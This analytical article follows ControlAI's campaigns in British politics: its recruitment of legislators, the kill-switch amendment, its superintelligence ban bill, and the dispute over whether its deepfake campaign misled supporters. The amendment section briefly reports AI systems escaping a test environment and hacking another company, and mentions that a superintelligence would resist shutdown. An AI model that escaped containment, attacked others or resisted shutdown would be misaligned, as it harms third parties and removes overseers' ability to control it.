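ControlAI's lead over Zero Hour disappears if only MPs are counted, and the People's Pledge recruited MPs more than twice as fast as ControlAI. Support from members of the Lords and the devolved legislatures is useful, but they have fewer votes to lose and less power over British law. It is also doubtful that ControlAI used fewer resources than any comparable campaign, since lgonza puts its parliamentary staff at about three and Zero Hour's at one or two.

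The comparison is demanding for ControlAI because the other campaigns were mostly successful and their subjects were much more familiar. When ControlAI's campaign began, only one sitting legislator anywhere, the US congressman Ted Lieu, had signed a statement on extinction from AI. Zero Hour started after Parliament had adopted a net zero target, and the People's Pledge had a sympathetic press and dozens of Eurosceptic MPs. The Big Ask counted signatures on a parliamentary motion, which commit an MP to little.

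The study wrongly has ControlAI starting in December 2024 with no parliamentary contacts. García Martínez dates the first briefings to September, and counting from then lowers the overall rate from 94 supporters a year to about 75. ControlAI had also claimed 64 legislators as supporters of its deepfake ban a few months before. At least four of them, Lord Browne, Lord Clement-Jones, John McDonnell and Kevin Stewart, later signed the superintelligence statement. ControlAI may have had to approach them afresh, but they already knew the organisation.

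The comparison covers only recruitment, so it cannot show that signatures change policy, which critics doubt. According to government records in the same study, ministers held at least 530 meetings about AI with companies and other supporters of the industry from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI.

### Paid videos and work abroad

ControlAI also tries to reach the public, partly so that voters will press their representatives. Its mailing list has more than 200,000 people, about a quarter of them in Britain. lgonza estimates that over 10,000 emails from British subscribers led directly to five to ten signatures.

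Videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel drew few viewers, so it paid established creators instead. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, the channel's videos from 2025 and 2026 had received just over 8,000 views in total, while one paid collaboration reached 1.6 million and a sponsored episode of the science show *SciShow* reached 1.8 million. Miotti explained that many people now get their information from creators.

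View counts are a poor measure of persuasion. Hank Green, who made the *SciShow* episode, told the newspaper that he leaned towards thinking it "silly" that AI would kill everyone. He still takes the warnings seriously and wanted his audience to hear a range of opinions.

ControlAI has few staff abroad. In about nine months, one employee met 100 Canadian lawmakers, and the equivalent of 1.2 full-time staff in the United States briefed 18 members of Congress and aides in more than 90 congressional offices. ControlAI is also active in Germany. Its paper *Superintelligent AI* reports more than 400 lawmakers briefed across the four countries and more than 30 supporters in Canada. The Canadian briefings led to several hearings on superintelligence and a separate campaign for a ban.

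### The amendment and the bill

ControlAI first visibly influenced proposed legislation on 18 March 2026. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who had signed the statement, tabled an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that he had drafted with ControlAI's input. It would have let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency, such as a likely large-scale failure of critical infrastructure. The minister would also have had to report on the causes of such emergencies, including the development of superintelligence. Eleven MPs from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru co-sponsored the amendment.

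In July, OpenAI disclosed that AI systems it was testing had escaped their test environment and hacked into another company, Hugging Face. Sobel discussed the incident in a PoliticsHome article, *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, and urged the Lords to take up his "kill-switch" amendment that autumn. He conceded that the power to shut a system down had limits, because a superintelligence would resist, and announced a bill to stop anyone from building one.

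ControlAI wrote its *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* with the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg. The bill defines a superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage national security because it can neutralise or get around the government, armed forces, intelligence services or police. This definition avoids having to measure intelligence.

Because waiting for such a system to exist would defeat the purpose, the draft also covers three kinds of "precursor":

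- **Resources**, above all computing power. Large suppliers would have to record who their customers are, how much they use and, where known, what for. Any supplier would have to report suspected offences.
- **Skills**, such as hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing dangerous weapons without meaningful human direction. Developers would have to take precautions against improving their systems at these.
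- **Accelerants**, chiefly AI research that AI systems carry out largely by themselves. The draft would ban this outright.

The customer records follow the same banking model as the deepfake proposal, and the burden of proof again tends to fall on the developer. If a developer's work had materially improved a precursor skill, a court would presume a substantial risk that the work could lead to superintelligence. Individuals who developed superintelligence intentionally or recklessly could go to prison for life, and companies could be fined £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever was greater.

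The scope is wider than the word "superintelligence" suggests. Deliberately making an AI system materially better at hacking on its own would count as facilitating superintelligence, and good intentions would be no defence. A security firm that trained a model to break into computer systems to find and fix their weaknesses might therefore commit a serious crime.

Sobel introduced the bill on 8 September 2026 under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher speak briefly for a new law. Figueiredo (2026) reported the same day in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that ministers would not support it but were "exploring" narrower measures on national security. Bills introduced this way rarely become law without government support, as Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* points out.

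Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to support the bill and to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek an international agreement. ControlAI published the letter. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that the signatories included 15 former ministers and Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service. The letter is better evidence of support for prohibition than the 125 names on the statement, because it asked for a ban. Parliament scheduled the bill's second reading, its first full debate, for 13 November.

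In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill on 23 September that would permanently ban superintelligence. It would also pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) gives the bill little chance of passing in a Republican Congress and does not mention ControlAI. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026), published in TIME the same day, urges governments to act now instead of waiting for "another warning shot".

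### The government's own measures

That October, the British government proposed its own addition to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, a clause that would let it inspect AI companies, require them to test their models and punish those that refused. The clause would cover AI developers as suppliers to essential services such as energy companies. Smith (2026) objected in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that Parliament would have very little time to examine such broad powers. The clause is closer to the binding regulation in ControlAI's statement than to the ban in ControlAI's bill.

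On 30 November, Burnham said that AI was approaching a "dangerous tipping point" at which systems might improve themselves without human control. The Prime Minister's Office (2026), in *We need to draw a line in the sand*, attributed this judgement to his recent conversations with the government's AI Security Institute and the heads of AI companies. Burnham promised to put AI at the top of the G20 agenda, as the September letter had asked. However, his proposed agreement, the "Manchester Compact", does not include a ban on superintelligence. It calls for human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers and protection against misuse. Companies that met those conditions could keep building more powerful systems, whereas ControlAI maintains that nobody could control a superintelligence.

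## The dispute over whether the deepfake campaign fitted the mission

A ban on deepfakes would not directly prevent human extinction, but the campaign could still have served ControlAI's mission if the laws it asked for also restrained more dangerous AI, or if it brought in money and allies for later work. People close to ControlAI have offered both explanations, while a prominent critic has suggested that deepfakes were a pretext.

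### Deepfakes as a first step

Miotti and Wasil end *Combatting deepfakes* by describing deepfakes as one of the first clear cases of rapid AI progress threatening both individuals and society. They hope lawmakers will use the occasion to build guardrails against later threats, but do not say which ones. The word "extinction" appears only in their list of references, in the full title of *Taking control*.

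Connor Leahy, the head of Conjecture, was much more open. In January 2024, on his way to Davos to speak about deepfakes at an event alongside the World Economic Forum, he explained his strategy in TIME's *To Stop AI Killing Us All, First Regulate Deepfakes*. "We can start with just deepfakes, because this is a very politically popular position," he said. The interview does not mention ControlAI, but Leahy wanted to hold liable anyone who develops, distributes or hosts a system that can make deepfakes, which was almost the same as ControlAI's policy. Miotti has since said that Leahy leads ControlAI's work in the United States.

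Leahy thought that deepfakes and AGI posed the same kind of problem, because in both cases governments would fail if they punished only the end users. He also argued that the law need not catch every offender. A researcher who posts a better deepfake tool online currently faces no consequences, so even a moderate risk of punishment would change the decision to post it.

Parts of the deepfake proposal would carry over to more dangerous systems. A company that keeps its model on its own computers can withdraw it if it proves dangerous in any way. Miotti and Wasil supported their checks on cloud customers partly with a 2023 paper by Egan and Heim, which proposed such checks for the most advanced AI. ControlAI reused the idea in its superintelligence bill.

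But the proposal does not limit how capable a model may become. A developer could make its image generator refuse every request for a nude, verify all its customers, and still train a far more powerful system. Leahy's deterrence argument also applies only to harms that recur, where a penalty in one case makes the next developer more careful. After an extinction, nobody would be left to sue or deter. Leahy seems to have understood these limits, since in the same interview he asked for a separate cap on computing power and called both measures first steps.

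The case for the campaign therefore rests mostly on the hope that legislators who had dealt with deepfakes would be readier to deal with AGI. Leahy's own estimate left little time for such preparation, since he thought humanity might have one, two or five years and did not think it had ten. ControlAI spent about seven months mainly on deepfakes.

### Alfour's account

Gabriel Alfour gave a less flattering explanation two years later. He devised the Direct Institutional Plan, and the podcast Clearer Thinking describes him as an adviser to ControlAI. In *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, Alfour (2026) argues that people who fear extinction from AI keep finding respectable reasons not to tell the public and politicians about it. He says they do technical research instead, or raise awareness of AI without mentioning extinction. He calls this tendency the Spectre.

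Alfour says ControlAI ran its early, short campaigns on Bletchley, the EU AI Act and deepfakes "to get things going funding-wise", and that they covered extinction along with many other topics. ControlAI then raised enough money for a sustained campaign on superintelligence, which at first used traditional methods. The results were unclear, and staff could not tell how much they had contributed to events. He says the results noticeably improved only when staff began telling lawmakers directly about extinction.

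When a reader questioned him, Alfour replied that the passage was mainly an argument against running more campaigns like the one on deepfakes. The complaint about unclear results comes after the deepfake campaign in this sequence, so without his reply it might seem to be about something else. The complaint does fit that campaign, since nobody can show how much ControlAI contributed to the British laws that followed.

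The remark about funding is harder to assess because Alfour doesn't name the donors or explain why a deepfake campaign would attract people who wanted to prevent extinction. If it did attract them, the campaign helped pay for the direct approach he contrasts it with, and would deserve some credit for that approach's results.

According to Alfour, many policy experts had told ControlAI that extinction and superintelligence were too far outside the Overton window, the range of ideas that politicians can voice without seeming extreme. Some recommended working on current issues instead. ControlAI could have tested this advice sooner, though it may have lacked the money or staff to do so. Its briefings rely heavily on a 2023 statement in which AI scientists and company heads called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. ControlAI's *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers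 on the Threat from AI* describes politicians looking through the signatories and remarking that even Bill Gates was on the list. The statement came out about seven months before the deepfake campaign began, so ControlAI already had its most persuasive evidence.

### The accusation of bad faith

Alfour's post on LessWrong, a discussion site popular with people who worry about AI, drew some hostile comments. One critic was glad that ControlAI had stopped focusing on deepfakes, because he thought campaigns on current issues often lead to somewhat dishonest scaremongering. But he thought it was still an open question whether the direct approach of calling for a moratorium achieves more than incremental work, such as winning more support for the government's AI Security Institute.

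Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, went further and called the campaign page misleading. He said it greatly exaggerated the problem of deepfakes, used "extremely cherry-picked statistics" and relied on mood instead of argument. He also guessed that ControlAI had acted in bad faith and mainly wanted to slow AI down. He added that if AI posed no risk of extinction, regulating it substantially to stop deepfakes would be a very bad idea because it would do more harm than good.

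Alfour denied that the campaign had misled anyone. He said the page was for the general public and the full arguments were in a policy report on the same website. He also thought the page did contain arguments, namely that deepfakes make identity theft and fraud easier, that people use them to make pornography of women without their consent, and that a single photograph is enough to make anyone a target. He asked Habryka which parts of the text exaggerated the problem, and invited him to argue that regulation would cost too much.

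Habryka's guess about the motive was partly right. Leahy had said publicly that deepfakes were a way of getting to the issue of AGI, and Alfour's post gives funding as another reason. But ControlAI could want a ban both for its own sake and for what it might lead to, and *Combatting deepfakes* is mostly about actual victims. ControlAI also didn't hide the larger aim, since its *Poll Results* covered both dangers on one page.

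A person who saw only the campaign page would have learned much less. ControlAI wrote there about identity theft, fraud and sexual abuse, and urged readers to contact their representatives so that humanity could stay "in control of deepfakes". Those who did were supporting a strategy against superintelligence, perhaps without knowing it. That possibility supports Habryka's complaint better than the claim that ControlAI did not really care about deepfakes.

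Later in 2026, Miotti replied to a similar accusation, that ControlAI's leaders had been "quite consistently deceptive" and had deliberately blurred the risk of extinction with other issues. He wrote that Habryka had been making vague accusations for years, asked for sources, and listed eleven occasions on which he, Leahy or Alfour had spoken or written publicly about extinction. None of them falls between October 2023 and October 2024, the year that includes the whole deepfake campaign. However, he offered the list only as a few examples, and Leahy's TIME interview, which he left out, took place in that year. The list shows that ControlAI's leaders did not hide their views in general, but it does not show what they told the people they recruited against deepfakes.

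### The growth figures

Habryka did not say which statistics he had in mind, and the campaign page had few. ControlAI gave the share of deepfake videos that are sexually abusive, which is most of them, but that share does not show how many deepfake videos exist. It also reported that only 42% of Americans know what a deepfake is, which does not measure harm.

The most dramatic numbers are in *Combatting deepfakes*, where Miotti and Wasil write that between 2022 and 2023 deepfake sexual content grew by over 400% and deepfake fraud by 3,000%. They took the first figure from the website Home Security Heroes and the second from Onfido, which sells identity checks to businesses. They don't say whether the sexual content was counted in videos, images or something else, or whether "fraud" means attempts, successful thefts or money lost.

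They also leave out the starting numbers. A 3,000% increase means 31 times as many cases, which could be a rise from 10 to 310 or from 10,000 to 310,000. Comparing 2022 with 2023 also captures the first full year in which anyone could download a good image generator, since Stability AI released Stable Diffusion in August 2022. Growth from such a low base was bound to look dramatic, and it is little evidence of how common deepfakes had become or how fast they would continue to spread.

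Miotti and Wasil cite two companies that sell identity verification, Onfido and Regula. Regula is their source for the claim that more than a third of businesses had experienced deepfake fraud. Both companies benefit when customers worry about fraud, though that doesn't make their figures false.

Where Miotti and Wasil give absolute numbers, the problem looks less alarming. In one investment scam from January 2024, criminals spent over $15,000 on Facebook to promote more than 100 deepfakes of Rishi Sunak, which may have reached 400,000 people. This is a serious fraud, but readers can judge its size from these figures, which they couldn't do from a percentage alone.

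"Cherry-picked" is a stronger charge than "incomplete" because it implies that ControlAI knew of less alarming figures and left them out. Habryka gave no examples of such figures. There is clearer evidence that ControlAI overstated some of its other claims. The campaign page said it was "simply impossible" to create watermarks that AI cannot easily remove, whereas the Harvard researchers quoted in *Combatting deepfakes* wrote more cautiously that watermarks would likely fail against a determined attacker. In their main real-world example of why cloud providers need legal duties, Miotti and Wasil also imply that Amazon stopped supplying computing power to the AI company Civitai after researchers found child sexual abuse material in its data. The article they cite is about a different company, OctoML, ending its partnership with Civitai.

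### Campaigning on present harms

Any group that worries about extinction has to decide whether to begin with problems that people already recognise, so the disagreement extends beyond this campaign. There are good reasons to do so. Few people in ControlAI's polls opposed a deepfake ban, and *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* cites research in which American voters cared more about job losses and deepfakes than about catastrophic risks. A campaign on deepfakes is also hard to dismiss as out of touch. The same article reports that Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, made that criticism of AI safety advocates and told them to talk to people who actually use and sell AI.

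Deepfakes also do real harm, and the girls in New Jersey needed help whether or not superintelligence is ever built. A legislature that has never regulated AI developers may learn from starting with a limited problem. British lawmakers, for instance, could extend the burden of proof in the nudification ban to more dangerous models. Campaigners can take this approach honestly if they tell their supporters about both concerns.

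Alfour's own standard for honesty is stricter. In the comments he wrote that people who work in AI policy and believe in extinction risk should make that belief abundantly clear. He thought it would be bad for the AI Security Institute to leave extinction out of its report on AI trends if its staff mainly cared about extinction. *Combatting deepfakes* does not meet this standard, since it mentions extinction only in a reference. Alfour could reply that this failure is why ControlAI changed course, but it makes his denial that the campaign misled anyone harder to defend.

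The other difficulty is that support for one cause may not transfer to the next. An actor who joined the coalition to protect her voice has no particular reason to care about the size of training runs, and a law against digital replicas might give her everything she wanted. Leahy himself worried about symbolic laws that change nothing, and politicians who have banned nudification apps may feel they have dealt with AI.

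Broad coalitions can also pull a campaign towards aims its organisers don't share. A questioner asked Miotti what would happen if a ban on superintelligence strengthened a faction that wanted to ban other technologies too. Miotti said this would be bad, though better than extinction, and that the risk was one reason ControlAI limits its message to superintelligence.

ControlAI now says on its page about its American work that it does not support policies, such as moratoriums on data centres, that fail to address the risk of extinction from superintelligence. That rule would almost certainly exclude the deepfake ban.

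### Comparing the two lists of supporters

ControlAI's two lists of British legislators allow a rough test of Alfour's claim that the direct approach works better. The table's superintelligence figures come from lgonza, except the starting date, which is from García Martínez.

| | Deepfake ban | Superintelligence statement |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters | 64 | 125 |
| Period | December 2023 to June 2024, about 7 months | September 2024 to 5 May 2026, about 20 months |
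| Supporters per month | about 9 | about 6 |
| Staff working on British legislators | unknown | about 3 |

The deepfake campaign recruited supporters faster. lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* puts the later campaign at sixteen months, which raises its rate only to about eight supporters a month. Without staff numbers for the first campaign, nobody can say which campaign took less work per signature.

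The deepfake statement was much easier to sign, however. Deepfakes were familiar, almost no voter objected to a ban, and signers did not have to say that AI might kill everybody. A somewhat lower rate is respectable for a much stranger subject. It supports Alfour's narrower point that the experts were wrong to think politicians would not engage with extinction, but it does not support the idea that the deepfake campaign was worse at getting signatures.

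Alfour also expected growth in support to accelerate, but the later totals do not show that. ControlAI had 100 supporters in December 2025, 112 when he wrote in February and 125 in early May. That is about five more a month, slightly slower than before. This may be because ControlAI was shifting its effort from collecting signatures to getting existing supporters to act.

ControlAI's contacts from its first list may also have helped it build the second, since at least four people, including Lord Browne, are on both. Four out of 125 is a small share, and Viscount Camrose's signature shows that people could sign the second without sympathizing with the first cause. But Alfour does not consider whether the earlier contacts made the later work easier.

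Legislators' actions after signing are better evidence for his view. Alex Sobel took an amendment and then a bill to the Commons with ControlAI's help, but nobody seems to have introduced its deepfake bill. Even this comparison is not quite fair, because the amendment came about eighteen months after the first superintelligence briefings, and ControlAI gave up on deepfakes after seven months.

The critic who was glad to see the deepfake campaign end thought the signatures proved very little. He counted only 35 MPs among the 112 supporters, out of 650 in the Commons. He then searched online for what five of them, chosen at random, had said about AI. Only one, Ben Lake, had spoken about superintelligence. For the other four, he found either nothing or comments on deepfakes, sexualised images made with Grok, and the effect of data centres on the climate. He also pointed out that 33 MPs had signed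 a motion that month on the risks of AI chatbots, so a few dozen signatures on a critical statement about AI might not be hard to get. He said he would find it more convincing if MPs treated an AI takeover as one of their main political issues.

Five MPs is a tiny sample, and an online search can miss a question to a minister or a private conversation. His objection is still serious, and it applies equally to the 64 supporters of the deepfake ban, whose statement was just as easy to sign. Another commenter said that information may be enough to get politicians to sign a vague statement, but that they would have to be persuaded of the whole argument to pass a law that costs companies a great deal of money.

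Alfour answered that ControlAI wanted a series of public actions, each harder and more important than the last. The September 2026 letter to the prime minister was a harder step than the original statement, but it had far fewer signatories.
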